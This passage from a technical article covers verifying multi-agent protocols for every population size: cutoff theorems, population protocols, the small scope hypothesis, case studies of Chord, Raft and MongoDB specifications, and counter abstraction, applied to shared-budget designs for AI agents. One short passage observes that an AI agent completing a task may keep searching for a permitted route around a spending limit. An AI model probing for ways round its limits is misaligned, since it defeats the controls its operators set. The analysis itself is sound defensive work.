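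The rounds in the example are broadcasts, in which one agent sends a message and all the others react in the same step. Bloem and colleagues explain that an algorithm can decide, for all population sizes at once, whether agents in a broadcast protocol can ever enter a given bad state. Liveness properties are undecidable for the same protocols. Even for bad states, the smallest population that fails can be very large. Jaber and colleagues conclude from an earlier complexity proof that no primitive recursive function of the protocol's size bounds the number of agents an engineer would have to check. A program can compute any primitive recursive function using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. These functions include 2ⁿ and even a tower of n exponents, and both would be too low for some broadcast protocols.

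### Agents that meet in pairs

Behavior that appears only with many agents doesn't require broadcasts. In a population protocol, identical agents with a fixed set of states meet in random pairs, and each meeting can change the states of both. Researchers introduced the model in 2004 to study networks of simple mobile sensors. *Lower Bounds on the State Complexity of Population Protocols* (Czerner, Esparza and Leroux, 2021) gives an example in which every agent starts with value 1. When two agents with the same value meet, one takes the sum and the other drops to 0. The values always add up to the number of agents, so an agent can reach value 2ᵏ only if there are at least 2ᵏ agents.

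An agent in this protocol needs only k + 2 states, one for 0 and one for each power of two from 1 to 2ᵏ. With 12 states the top value is 1,024, and with 22 it is 1,048,576. A coordination protocol could contain the same pattern if it let agents pool their unused quotas. If the requirement were that no agent ever holds 1,024 units, every instance with up to 1,023 agents would pass, and the instance with 1,024 agents would fail.

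If all agents start in the same state and interact only in pairs, a protocol with n states needs at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ agents to reach any state that some population can reach. An agent can enter a new state only by meeting another agent, when both are in states already known to be reachable. Two separate groups can each supply one of these agents, so each new state needs at most twice the largest number of agents needed for any earlier state.

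This argument fails if the protocol has a leader, an extra agent with a special role, because the two groups can't both contain the leader. In 2018, Blondin, Esparza and Jaax built protocols with leaders in which the behaviour changes only at a doubly exponential number of agents, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a number of states proportional to n. Some agent in these protocols eventually detects that the population has reached the threshold, so the change can be an agent entering a bad state. An orchestrator in an AI agent system is a leader in this sense.

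Czerner (2022), in *Leaderless Population Protocols Decide Double-exponential Thresholds*, then achieved similar thresholds without a leader. In his protocols, the agents eventually all agree on "no" below the threshold and "yes" at or above it. For n = 5 the threshold is at least 4.3 billion agents. For n = 6 it is at least 1.8·10¹⁹, although each agent needs only a few more states.

The method makes the agents count. Agents that meet only in pairs can detect that some agent is in a given state but not that none is, so they can't directly tell when a counter is empty. Czerner's solution, which builds on a technique by Lipton, pairs each counter with a second counter and keeps their sum at a fixed number k. The first is empty exactly when the second holds k. Agents that can count to k can therefore test two such counters for zero and use them together to count to k². Each repetition squares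 the number, from 2 to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion.

No agent in Czerner's protocol ever confirms that the population has reached the threshold. The agents accept provisionally and keep checking for errors. The threshold therefore affects the answer they finally settle on, and the bound of 2ⁿ⁻¹ for reaching a bad state still applies. But an engineer who checked this final answer for every population small enough for a computer to search would get "no" every time.

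*Population Protocols* (2021), an overview of the subject, conjectured that protocols without a leader could delay a change to at most an exponential number of agents. Czerner's construction refuted this a year later. Czerner and colleagues had also proved that thresholds in protocols without a leader can't grow faster than doubly exponentially.

### Features that delay a fault

Design A is an ordinary mistake, but researchers built most of the other examples specifically to delay the change, so those examples show that a late change is possible but not how common it is. They still share features that an engineer can look for in a real protocol.

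Counting is one reason a fault can need many agents. Design A adds up spending, the merging protocol adds up values, and the protocol with two cycles uses up one worker per round. Agent protocols count whenever they have quotas, approvals or a pool of workers that can run out. An engineer can scale down a limit that the protocol states as a number, but in the protocol with two cycles the limit results from how the cycles interact, so there is no stated number to scale down.

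Global synchronisation, where every agent has to move at the same moment, makes counting more powerful. The group can keep track of how many rounds have passed, and no agent can stay behind and do nothing. Revoking permissions along a whole chain at once is a step of this kind, as is starting a new phase only after every agent has reported.

In the protocols that Bloem and colleagues call guarded, an agent may wait until some other agent is in a certain state, or until all the others are. Algorithms exist for verifying protocols with only the first kind of condition, and many with only the second, for any number of agents. For protocols that freely mix the two, the problem is undecidable. An agent protocol might easily contain both. For example, an agent might need another agent's approval to make a change, and then have to wait until all the others are idle before it can start.

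The difficulty of checking every population size also depends on the exact property. *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols Is Easy* (Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin, 2020) compares two questions about agents that interact in pairs. An algorithm can quickly decide whether any population can reach a point where at least one agent is in a given state. But no algorithm can decide whether exactly one agent can be in that state within a running time bounded by a tower of exponentials of fixed height. For a fixed number of agents, most properties of these protocols are as hard to check as one another. An easy search with three agents therefore doesn't mean that the question is easy for all sizes.

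Verification is undecidable for rings because agents can pass memory from neighbour to neighbour. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar result for networks in which each message reaches only the sender's neighbours. If the network can contain arbitrarily long paths, it is generally undecidable whether an agent can ever enter a given state, because two long lines of agents can store the two counters. Fully connected networks are an exception. The question is also decidable if path length has a fixed limit, even when the number of agents is unlimited.

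A delegation tree without a depth limit can contain arbitrarily long paths of agents that can each store information and pass it on. Limiting the depth removes these paths but still lets each agent delegate to any number of others. The result for networks applies directly only if agents communicate along the tree in the same way, but it is a good reason to set a depth limit before trying to verify the protocol for every N.

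## How often small instances have been enough

How often ordinary faults need many agents is an empirical question, and engineers who rely on small checks usually answer it with the small scope hypothesis. Daniel Jackson of MIT proposed the hypothesis in connection with Alloy, a modelling language he designed. Its tool, the Alloy Analyzer, examines every instance of a model within a chosen scope, which sets a maximum number for each kind of object, such as three agents, two locks and four messages.

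The small scope hypothesis is that most faults have a small counterexample. If it is right, in a large collection of faulty models, the smallest scope at which each one violates its property would usually be small. "Most" and "small" have no numerical definition, and the hypothesis allows exceptions.

Alexandr Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2003 on data structures written in Java. They planted faults by making small changes to the code, ran the altered programs on every valid input up to a given size, and counted the faults found at each size. Small inputs exposed almost all of them. But the faults were small mistakes in code that handles one request at a time, so we can infer little from the result about many agents acting at once.

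### Failures in five production systems

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 serious failures that users had run into, randomly sampled from the issue trackers of five widely used distributed systems: the databases Cassandra and HBase, the file system HDFS, the data-processing framework MapReduce and the key-value store Redis. They read the report, logs, source code and fix for each failure, and reproduced 73 of the failures. They then worked out the smallest number of nodes (machines or server processes) and input events needed to trigger each failure.

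| At most | Nodes, all failures | Nodes, catastrophic failures | Input events, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 43% | 23% |
| 2 | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 90% |

The systems typically ran on many nodes when they failed, but three were almost always enough to reproduce the failure. One HDFS failure takes three nodes and three events. A user uploads a block of data and then appends to it, which changes the block's version number, but the coordinating node still has the old number in its queue of blocks to copy. When a second storage node starts up, the coordinator instructs the first storage node to send it the old version. The first node rejects the request every time, so the block never gets its second copy.

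The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. Failures that depend on order are hard to find by testing but well suited to model checking, which tries every order.

About four of the 198 failures needed more than three nodes, and all but one of these needed fewer than ten. The exception, in Redis, needed more than 1,024 because it occurred when there were more simultaneous client connections than the operating system allowed. The code mishandled the resulting error, and the whole cluster hung. This fault resembles design A, since a fixed limit determines how many participants are needed to trigger it. Three clients would be enough to show it in a model with an operating-system limit of two connections, but the modeller would have to think of including that limit.

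Yuan and colleagues point out that large clusters still fail more often, because they run more varied workloads and have more broken hardware. Their result is about what is needed to reproduce a failure once someone knows the sequence of events.

Many of these failures also came from coding mistakes, which a model of the protocol would leave out. Of the 48 catastrophic failures, which cut off most or all users, 92% came from code that mishandled an error the software had already detected. One disabled a 4,000-node MapReduce cluster because a developer had left only a "TODO" comment and a log message in place of the recovery code. Exposing an unwritten error handler doesn't take 4,000 nodes, but that doesn't mean three are enough to expose a flaw in the rules for sharing a budget.

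### The Chord ring

Chord is closer to an agent protocol, because its faults were in the rules themselves. It was published in 2001 and lets computers store and find data without a central server. The computers, or nodes, form a ring in order of their numerical identifiers. Each node keeps a list of the next r nodes, called its successors, and repairs the list by querying its neighbours when nodes join or fail. Once joins and failures stop, these repairs should eventually leave every node able to reach every other. Chord's designers advertised it as provably correct.

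In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012), Pamela Zave modelled the Chord protocol in Alloy under its designers' assumptions about failures. None of the seven properties the designers had claimed as invariants held in the 2001 version. Four of them are essential, because the protocol can't repair the damage once one of them fails. The events below are single protocol steps, counted from Zave's descriptions.

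| Fault | Nodes involved | Events |
|---|---|---|
| A new node loses its only link to the ring | 4 | 3 |
| The ring breaks | 3 | 5 |
| The ring splits in two | 2 members and 2 newcomers | 14 |
| The ring ends up in the wrong order | 3 members and 3 newcomers | 21 |

Consider a ring of two nodes, A and B, in which each node lists two successors. Each has the other as its first successor and itself as its second. Two new nodes join, one in each gap, and become the first successors of A and B, whose second entries stay the same. Both new nodes then fail before those second entries are updated. A and B fall back on them, which splits the ring into two rings of one node each.

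Zave found a version of this fault for every ring size. Even-sized rings split, and odd-sized rings of three or more nodes end up in the wrong order. Every gap needs its own newcomer, so the two-node version can't be reproduced in a ring of 1,000 by leaving the other 998 nodes idle. The larger ring's fault takes many more steps to produce.

Six nodes are enough to show all of these faults, but a six-node model could still have missed them. Chord is correct if nodes only join and never fail, so a model without failures would pass at every size. The initial state also matters, and the original protocol starts with a single node. If two more nodes join and the first then fails, the two can't find each other because their successor lists contain only the first node. This fault needs only three nodes, but Zave did not report it until several years after her first analysis.

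Critics replied that anyone implementing Chord would notice and fix these flaws, or that the flaws would almost never cause trouble in practice. Zave answered that at least one published implementation still contained some of them. She also argued that nobody could call the bad runs improbable for all implementations without making assumptions about each implementation's timing.

Zave (2015), in *How to Make Chord Correct*, then presented a repaired protocol. The Alloy Analyzer checked that each step preserved its invariant in every network with up to nine nodes and lists of up to three successors. She gave three reasons for counting this as a proof:

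- The remaining problems arise when a successor list is long enough to wrap around the whole ring, which becomes harder as the ring grows. Nine nodes are three times the longest list.
- Rings are highly symmetric. For properties of neighbouring pairs, Emerson and Namjoshi had proved that rings of four nodes show every possible counterexample. Zave acknowledged that this didn't apply directly, because Chord's properties concern the whole ring.
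- With lists of two successors, going from five nodes to six had revealed many new behaviours, while going from six to seven had revealed none.

The third reason is weak by itself. An engineer who had stopped at five nodes would have missed a great deal, and a larger size can still reveal something new after several sizes have revealed nothing. The two-cycle protocol described earlier passes at every population size up to 15 and fails at 16.

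A year later, *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) made the first reason precise in a proof for rings of any size. Zave calls a node principal if no successor list skips over it. A successor list has r entries, or r + 1 counting its owner. If there are at least r + 1 principal nodes, a list that wrapped around the ring and repeated an entry would have to include all of them plus the repeat, which is at least r + 2 entries. Therefore no list can wrap around. A typical Chord network has r between 2 and 5, so three to six principal nodes are enough to protect a network of millions. The argument also requires every list to contain at least one live node, which the protocol assumes.

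The small check was therefore a good guide to the repaired protocol, but Zave could be sure of this only after she had the general proof. The check also helped her find that proof by showing which statements were worth trying to prove. According to *It Takes a Village* (2025), a paper on gaps in protocol specifications, the invariant behind the proof looks nothing like the properties Chord's designers had claimed.

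The general proof needed a correction too. On a web page also called *How to Make Chord Correct*, Zave replaced one step of the argument that successor lists stay in order, without changing the conclusion. She had kept the Alloy model partly to guard against human error in the long informal proof. A bounded check can expose a false step in such a proof if the step fails in a small ring, but it can't replace the proof.

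### Two membership changes in Raft

Raft is a protocol that keeps identical logs on a group of servers. The servers elect a leader by majority vote for each numbered term. An entry is committed once a majority of the group has stored it, and the group must never lose a committed entry. In his 2014 dissertation, Diego Ongaro, one of Raft's designers, proposed changing the group by adding or removing one server at a time. Any majority of the old group then shares at least one server with any majority of the new group, so the two can't make conflicting decisions.

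That reasoning covers a single change. In 2015 Ongaro announced that the method could fail when two leaders each begin a different change from the same group. One version needs only four servers:

1. Server 1 leads servers 1 to 4. It writes an entry that removes server 2, then loses contact before copying the entry to anyone.
2. Servers 2, 3 and 4 elect server 2 as the new leader.
3. Server 2 writes an entry that removes server 1 and copies it to server 4. The new group is servers 2, 3 and 4, so two copies are a majority and the entry is committed.
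4. Server 1 reconnects. According to its own log, the group is servers 1, 3 and 4. Server 3 has seen neither entry and votes for it, which gives server 1 a majority.
5. Server 1 copies its log to server 4 and overwrites the committed entry.

This pattern can't occur if the original group has three servers. With any odd number, a majority after one of the changes always shares a server with a majority after the other, and that server prevents the conflict. The pattern can't occur with two servers either, because server 2 would need server 1's vote at step 2, and server 1, whose log is more up to date, would refuse. An engineer who checked this pattern only with groups of two and three would miss the counterexample, which has four servers.

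Ongaro's fix requires a new leader to commit an entry in its own term before it starts a membership change. His earlier TLA+ specification of Raft left out membership changes, so checking it with more servers could not have exposed the fault.

### The second router

For *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 95 TLA+ specifications to test how well AI agents can write proofs about real systems. Engineers had already model checked most of these specifications heavily, but Cheng and colleagues still found 46 specification problems while preparing the tasks, 35 of which now have fixes. One was certainly a fault that small checks had missed, but the others may be different kinds of problem, so 46 isn't a count of such misses.

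An AI agent found an error in the specification of transactions in MongoDB, a database that spreads its data over many servers, which clients reach through routers. The specification was supposed to guarantee snapshot isolation, which means that everything a transaction reads comes from the same moment. But it let one transaction use two routers with different read timestamps. For example, suppose another transaction moves 10 dollars from account X to account Y. The first transaction could use one router to read X as it was before the transfer and the other to read Y as it was afterwards, and so count the 10 dollars twice.

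The engineers' model checking had used a single router, so it could not find this behaviour, which requires a mismatch between routers. Checking more transactions or more data would not have helped. Cheng and colleagues describe the behaviour as something the specification allowed by mistake, so the case doesn't show that MongoDB's software breaks isolation.

This is consistent with the small scope hypothesis, because the counterexample has only two routers. In Jackson's version, the scope limits the number of objects of every kind, including routers. The engineers had checked a small number of routers but had not tried every small number.

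An agent protocol can have the same weakness. Design C keeps to the cap only because a single payment service holds the balance. Suppose the organisation adds a second service to handle the load, and each service keeps its own copy of the balance, which doesn't reflect payments made through the other. With a cap of 1 and an individual limit of 1, two agents can each pay 1 through different services, for a total of 2. A check with one service passes for two agents and would pass for a thousand, but a check with two services and two agents fails after two payments. Designers also tend to think of the orchestrator, the permission server and the ledger as single components.

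### Predicting from past faults

The 98% that Yuan and colleagues found covers only failures that somebody reported and developers confirmed and resolved. A fault that needs 500 nodes and a rare order of events is less likely to be in the sample, because it is harder to reproduce. A silent fault may never be reported, as when agents running design B overspend and leave a balance that looks correct. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because the developers had already tested these systems thoroughly, presumably mostly on small clusters, and had removed many faults that appear with few nodes. Nobody can tell from the sample which bias is larger.

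The estimate is also subject to sampling error. If about four of 198 randomly sampled failures needed more than three nodes, the true share among comparable failures could plausibly be between 0.5% and 5%.

The method can also determine the sizes of the faults that researchers find. The TLC searches that found faults in A2A, MCP and other agent protocols could not have found one that needs five agents, because their models had at most four. These searches confirm that some faults in agent protocols need only a few agents, but they can't show what share of all faults do. To estimate that share more fairly, researchers could start from failures in deployed agent systems of any size and reproduce each one with as few agents as possible, as Yuan and colleagues did with servers.

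Even a reliable percentage would not settle whether a particular protocol is correct. Let p be the probability, before any check, that the protocol has a fault, and q the share of such faults that a small check exposes. If the protocol passes, the probability that it is still faulty is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). With p = 0.5, this is about 2% if q = 0.98 and about 17% if q = 0.8. A 2% risk may be acceptable for a tool that schedules meetings, but probably not for one that controls payments.

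The right value of q depends on the protocol, so an average over databases may be badly wrong for a particular one. For a three-agent model of design A that keeps the real budget and limits, q can be zero for overspending. Protocols with quotas, pools of workers or steps that every agent takes together need their own estimate, which can't be derived from the failures of five storage and data-processing systems. Yuan and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of distributed system, such as telephone networks.

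Servers also tend to meet a bad sequence of events by accident, whereas an AI agent trying to complete a task may keep looking for a permitted route around a limit. An attacker who controls some agents can look for one deliberately. If the attacker can easily register new agents, they can bring about a fault that needs 501 of them, even if it would rarely happen by accident.

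## Cutoffs that carry a small check to every population

For some protocols, a theorem can take the place of such estimates. It gives a number c, called a cutoff, such that the result of a check with c agents also holds for every larger population. Two definitions are in use:

- **Checking every size up to c:** if M(1), M(2), …, M(c) all satisfy P, then M(N) satisfies P for every N.
- **Checking only size c:** M(c) satisfies P exactly when M(N) satisfies P for every N ≥ c.

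The second definition requires one search instead of c, but it doesn't cover populations smaller than c. Suppose again that a payment needs the approval of at least half of all agents, and that no agent should be able to approve its own payment alone. The ban on self-approval fails with one or two agents and holds with three or more. A search with three agents therefore passes, and 3 is a cutoff in the second sense despite the failures in smaller populations. The two definitions agree when extra agents can do nothing, because any counterexample in a small population is then also possible in every larger one.

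For a single protocol and a single safety property, a cutoff in the first sense always exists, as explained earlier, and so does one in the second sense. If infinitely many sizes fail, any failing size is a cutoff in the second sense; otherwise, any size above the last failing one is. But finding a cutoff this way requires already knowing which populations fail. A useful theorem has to give a c that depends only on the protocol's description and is small enough to search. Design A's cutoff is easy to compute from C and L, but it can be far too large to search. Because parameterised verification is undecidable in general, each theorem covers only a restricted class of protocols.

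### Removing agents and copying them

Most cutoff proofs compare runs with different numbers of agents. For a property about k particular agents, such as "agents 1 and 2 never hold the lock together", the proof has two parts.

The first half of the proof turns a run with many agents into a run with few by deleting agents that the property doesn't mention. The remaining agents must still be able to take all their steps. If a step depended on a deleted agent, the proof has to keep a representative that makes the same step possible.

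The second half adds agents to a small run. The extra agents can sometimes stay idle. If the protocol has steps that all agents take together, idle agents would block those steps, so each extra agent copies an existing one instead. A copy of agent 1 is ready for a joint step whenever agent 1 is.

Copying takes extra steps, during which the agents the property describes don't change state, so cutoff theorems usually exclude properties that refer to "the next step".

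### Token rings

In 1995, Emerson and Namjoshi applied this kind of argument to rings in which identical agents pass a token in one direction. The token carries no information, and every agent that receives it eventually passes it on. According to the summary of the result by Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues in *Parameterized model checking of token-passing systems* (2014), checking rings up to a cutoff size is enough to verify rings of every size.

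For the agents in the property, a stretch of other agents just receives the token at one end and passes it on from the other some time later. A single agent can do the same, so the small ring needs the agents in the property plus one for each stretch between them.

| Property about | Agents in the property | Agents standing in for the rest | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| one agent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| two neighbours | 2 | 1 | 3 |
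| any two agents | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| two neighbours and a third agent | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A protocol in which agents take turns editing a shared file could fit this model. To show that no two agents ever edit at once, an engineer would check a ring of four agents. If the token also carried the remaining budget from agent to agent, the theorem would no longer apply.

Similar results hold for networks of other shapes, provided the agents can't choose which neighbour receives the token. An AI agent that picks the best agent for the next subtask breaks that condition. *Model Checking Parameterised Multi-Token Systems via the Composition Method* (Aminof and Rubin, 2016) allows several tokens that carry values, on arbitrary networks. One of its two constraints on the agents is Emerson and Namjoshi's assumption that agents eventually pass tokens on.

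### Agents that wait for one another

In 2000, Emerson and Kahlon found cutoffs for agents that interact only through guards, which are conditions on the local states of the other agents. Suppose first that every guard requires some other agent to be in a certain state, such as a reviewer who is ready. Take a run in which one agent does something wrong. A smaller run with the same violation keeps that agent and, for each local state entered during the original run, one agent that copies the first agent to reach that state and then stays there. Whenever a guard requires an agent in some state, one is already there. If each agent has |S| possible local states, the violation therefore needs at most |S| + 1 agents. Their cutoff for a property of one agent is |S| + 2, because it also covers infinite runs.

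This number can be too large to use. With C = 50 and L = 10, an agent in design B has up to 572 local states, so the cutoff would be 574 if such agents interacted through guards. Later researchers instead derived cutoffs from the number of different guards, which is often much smaller.

Suppose every guard requires all the other agents to be in certain states, such as idle. Deleting agents can only make these guards easier to satisfy, so a violation that involves k agents also occurs when those k are alone. It also occurs in larger populations, because the extra agents can wait in their initial state, provided every guard accepts it. The cutoff for an invariant about k agents is therefore k. Checking for deadlocks requires a larger cutoff, because deleting agents might remove the ones that were blocking the others.

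Verification is undecidable for protocols that freely mix both kinds of guard, but Jaber and colleagues found restricted combinations with small cutoffs. They model an agreement protocol, such as a leader election, as a single step in which the whole group selects up to a fixed number of agents. This assumes that the agreement protocol has been verified separately.

### An automatic method for multi-agent systems

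Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, built a tool that computes the cutoff automatically. The engineer defines a template agent by its finite set of local states, its initial state and the actions it may take in each state. The instance with N agents consists of N copies of this template. An agent takes an asynchronous action alone, while all agents take a synchronous action at the same time.

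Properties in this method can describe what agents know as well as what they do. An agent knows a fact in a given state if the fact is true in every reachable state where that agent has the same local state. A property refers to k different agents and must hold for every choice of k agents. Since all the agents are copies, checking it for agents 1 to k is enough.

The cutoff is exactly k. A run with N agents is still valid after deleting all but the first k, because the deleted agents' asynchronous actions affect nobody else and the first k can still take any synchronous action that all N could take. A run with k agents can be extended to N by having every extra agent repeat each asynchronous action of agent 1 immediately after agent 1 takes it, so that the extra agents are also ready for the next synchronous action.

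Kouvaros and Lomuscio's example has any number of robots, each moving forward along its own track from position 0. A robot should stop between positions 2 and 4, but its position sensor can be wrong by one in either direction. The robot therefore halts when the sensor first shows 3 or more. A synchronous action prevents any robot from moving twice before the others have moved once.

Two of the properties concern a single robot, so their cutoff is 1. The robot never halts before position 2, and it never leaves the target region once it is there. Two others concern pairs of robots, so their cutoff is 2. The first is that when a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the target region, and this holds in the two-robot check. The second is that it also knows the others have halted, and this fails because their sensors may show different values. Both results apply to every population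 of two or more robots.

The tool, MCMAS-P, extends MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. It counts the agents in the property, builds an instance of that size and checks it. The two-robot check took less than 0.1 seconds. MCMAS represents sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing states one by one as TLC does. It could therefore check 60 robots directly, with 3.6·10⁵⁷ states, in about 14 minutes. With 90 robots it reached the one-hour time limit.

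### Adding a lock or a controller

Agents in this first method can't compete for anything, such as a lock that keeps other agents out, although one agent can hold up the others by not being ready for a synchronous action. The follow-up paper, *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, removes this limitation by adding a second template, the environment, which can represent a lock or a controller. One agent can then act jointly with the environment while the other agents do nothing.

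The example is a tunnel with room for one train. Each train is waiting, in the tunnel, or away. A controller shows a green light when the tunnel is free and a red light when it is occupied. Entering and leaving the tunnel are joint actions of one train and the controller, and each changes the light. A train that is away can return to waiting without involving the controller.

Before using a cutoff, MCMAS-P tests whether the environment can keep up with a single agent:

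1. Build the instance with one agent and the environment.
2. For each joint action, check that whenever the agent is ready to take it, the environment is ready too.
3. If every check passes, set the cutoff to 2 or to the number of agents in the property, whichever is larger.
4. Build the instance of that size and check the property.

The environment must also permit each joint action in exactly one of its own states. Under these conditions, between steps that all agents take together, the environment must return to the state it started from before it can interact with a different agent. A deleted agent's interactions with the environment therefore form complete loops, and removing them doesn't affect the remaining agents.

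The tunnel passes the test, so the cutoff is 2. The two-train instance has eight states, and checking them shows that, for any number of trains, a train in the tunnel always knows that no other train is there. A direct search with 60 trains took 22 minutes, and one with 80 timed out after an hour.

Design C also passes with C = 1 and L = 1. The payment service permits a payment only when the balance is 1, and the balance is always 1 when a lone agent still has money to spend. The property "no two agents have both paid" has a cutoff of 2. Checking the two-agent instance, which has three states, therefore proves that design C never exceeds a cap of one unit, for any number of agents.

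With a cap of two units, this proof no longer works. The service now permits payments at two different balances, which breaks the condition that it permit each action in one state only. Splitting the payment into two actions, one for each balance, would still fail the test, because a lone agent would be ready for both actions from the start while the service permits only one. Design C is still correct with these constants. The test is sufficient but not necessary for a cutoff, so failing it doesn't show that the protocol is wrong.

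Some systems have no single cutoff for a whole class of properties. Kouvaros and Lomuscio construct one in which an agent can go round a loop only after another agent has permanently dropped out. In a system of c agents, if one agent goes round the loop c − 1 times, no other agent ever enters it, because all the others have dropped out. This property is false with c + 1 agents. It refers to only two agents, whatever the value of c, so the number of agents a property refers to can't always give the cutoff. A pool of workers that each handle one job and then shut down could behave the same way.

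This method allows only one agent template. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) extends the approach to agents with different roles. It gives cutoff procedures for three classes of system, which differ in how agents interact with one another and with the environment.

### Agents that join and leave

In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019) studied systems that agents can join and leave during a run. Their model resembles the one with initially empty places described earlier. For the two classes of system below, they prove that checking it for every fixed N gives the right answer for the open system, including for liveness properties, if only finitely many agents take part in each run.

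The general problem is undecidable, again because agents can serve as counters.

In the first class, agents can react to which actions occur in a round but not to how many agents take each one. An algorithm can always decide whether such a system is correct. Protocols for mutual exclusion, such as locks, fall outside this class. In the second class, only one action happens at a time, as in the earlier papers. Correctness is still undecidable for these systems, so the procedure may end without an answer.

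A cutoff for a fixed population may not hold once agents can join. Kouvaros and colleagues show that it still holds if a newcomer waits for an action that all agents take together, and that action leaves it in the same state as the others. A protocol with phases meets this condition if newcomers enter only when a new phase begins. The procedure then checks every population size up to the cutoff instead of only the largest.

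They also checked a version of the tunnel in which trains can appear and disappear at any time. Two trains are still never in the tunnel together, but a train that disappears inside it leaves the light red forever. Similarly, an AI agent that crashes while holding a lock leaves it locked forever, unless the lock expires or someone else can release it.

### Deciding whether a cutoff exists

An algorithm can also be used to decide whether a particular protocol has a cutoff, instead of proving a theorem about a whole class of protocols. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, studied this problem for agents that meet in pairs and change state together. They ask whether there is a number B such that every population of at least B agents has some run that brings all of them to a final state. Smaller populations may have no such run.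 The property requires only that a good outcome be possible, so it isn't a safety property. It could express, for example, that all agents can finish their tasks and release their resources.

In a protocol without a leader, if populations of n and n + 1 agents can both finish, then so can every population of at least n² agents. For example, if populations of five and six can finish, then 28 agents can split into two groups of five and three groups of six, and each group can finish separately.

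Balasubramanian and colleagues used this fact to find much faster algorithms than Horn and Sangnier's. Their results depend on whether there is a leader and whether the meetings are symmetric. Meetings are symmetric if an agent that can request a meeting in a given state can also accept one in that state, and vice versa.

| | Ordinary meetings | Symmetric meetings |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | polynomial time (P-complete) | polynomial time, and very fast on many parallel processors (NC) |
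| One leader | decidable, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time | NP-complete |

The polynomial-time bound applies to deciding whether a cutoff exists. The cutoff itself can be exponentially large, so even when one exists, the search may be infeasible.

A leader makes the problem harder, partly because a population with a leader doesn't split into independent groups, and partly because the leader can use the other agents as counters. Horn and Sangnier used these counters to show that deciding whether a cutoff exists is at least as hard as deciding whether such counters can reach specified exact values, a problem known to be very difficult.

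Some questions can still be decided for every number of agents when the system has a leader, such as an orchestrator. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems*, Emerson and Namjoshi considered systems in which one control process and any number of identical user processes all move in step. They proved that an algorithm can decide whether properties in their logic hold for every number of users. The tunnel example also has a special participant, the controller, and its cutoff is 2.

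### What an agent protocol has to satisfy

The exact conditions differ between theorems, but five of them recur in some form.

| Condition | Why the proof needs it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the same role follow the same rules | one agent can copy another | ties settled by lowest identifier; permissions for one named agent |
| Each agent has finitely many local states, whatever N is | the small instance is finite, and some cutoffs depend on this number | growing message histories, version numbers and retry counts |
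| Agents don't store one another's identities | deleting or copying an agent leaves no wrong references | "acting on behalf of agent 7"; a list of approved colleagues |
| The communication pattern is fixed | the remaining agents interact as before | agents that create sub-agents or choose whom to contact |
| The property concerns a fixed number of agents | the proof can ignore everyone else | total spending; approval by a majority |

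Two agents with different LLMs can share a template if they have the same permissions, because the verification model usually leaves out the LLM. Agents with different permissions need separate roles and a cutoff theorem that covers several roles. An organisation that tailors permissions to each agent may have as many roles as agents, in which case no template has more than one copy.

When the second condition fails, engineers can sometimes make it hold by changing the model. Kouvaros and Lomuscio do this for agents whose variables have unbounded ranges in *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (2017). Predicate abstraction replaces such a variable with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about it. For a retry counter, the only question that matters may be whether it has reached the lockout threshold.

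Delegation violates both the third and fourth conditions. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, an agent has to know whose authority it is using, and it may pass part of that authority to an agent chosen during the run. A ring or a single controller can't represent this. If the engineer fixes the delegation chain at three agents so that a theorem applies, the result covers only chains of three, at best with any number of other agents outside the chain.

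A shared limit violates the fifth condition even when the agents are otherwise ideal for a cutoff. The agents in design A don't interact, and "no agent exceeds its own limit" has a cutoff of 1. But the cap applies to the sum over all N agents, so the property refers to more agents as the population grows. With C = 50 and L = 10, the engineer could instead check that no six agents together spend more than 50. This property has a cutoff of 6, and the check correctly fails. But the engineer has to compare C with L to choose six, and that comparison already reveals the fault.

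A lock that agents take and release one at a time is a much better candidate for a cutoff, provided the model doesn't need to record the holder's name. Rules about a single agent's own history are also much better candidates. Fernandez's argument that his one-agent results extend to any number of agents amounts to an informal cutoff of 1. If the organisation added a group-wide limit on approvals, the gatekeeper's decision about one agent would depend on the others, and the argument would need a new proof.

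## Counting agents by state

The cutoff test of Kouvaros and Lomuscio could not handle design C with a cap of two units, although the design is correct. Counting agents by state proves it correct for every N. If all agents follow the same rules and no rule refers to an agent by name, it doesn't matter which agents have paid, only how many. Counter abstraction therefore records only the number of agents in each local state.

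For a single N, counting reduces the number of states as much as symmetry reduction does. Counting also allows one condition, such as "at least two agents hold the lock", to describe states of every population size, and a search can work with such conditions directly.

Jaber and colleagues point out that counting loses no precision when the agents are identical. However, counts can't express statements about particular agents. For example, Delzanno (2000) notes in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Cache Coherence Protocols* that counts can express "no two caches are modified at once" but not "caches i and j are never modified at once".

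### Searching backwards from a violation

TLC searches forwards from the initial states. Searches over counts usually run backwards, from the states that violate the property:

1. List the smallest violating configurations. Each one also stands for every configuration with additional agents.
2. For each listed configuration, work out the smallest configurations from which one step can lead to it or to a larger one.
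3. Discard any that have at least as many agents in every state as a configuration already on the list, and add the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears, then see whether the list covers an initial state of any size.

In design C with C = 2 and L = 1, each agent has either paid one unit or paid nothing. The cap fails when three agents have paid.

| Round | Balance | Agents that have not paid | Agents that have paid |
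|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 or more | 3 or more |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or more | 2 or more |
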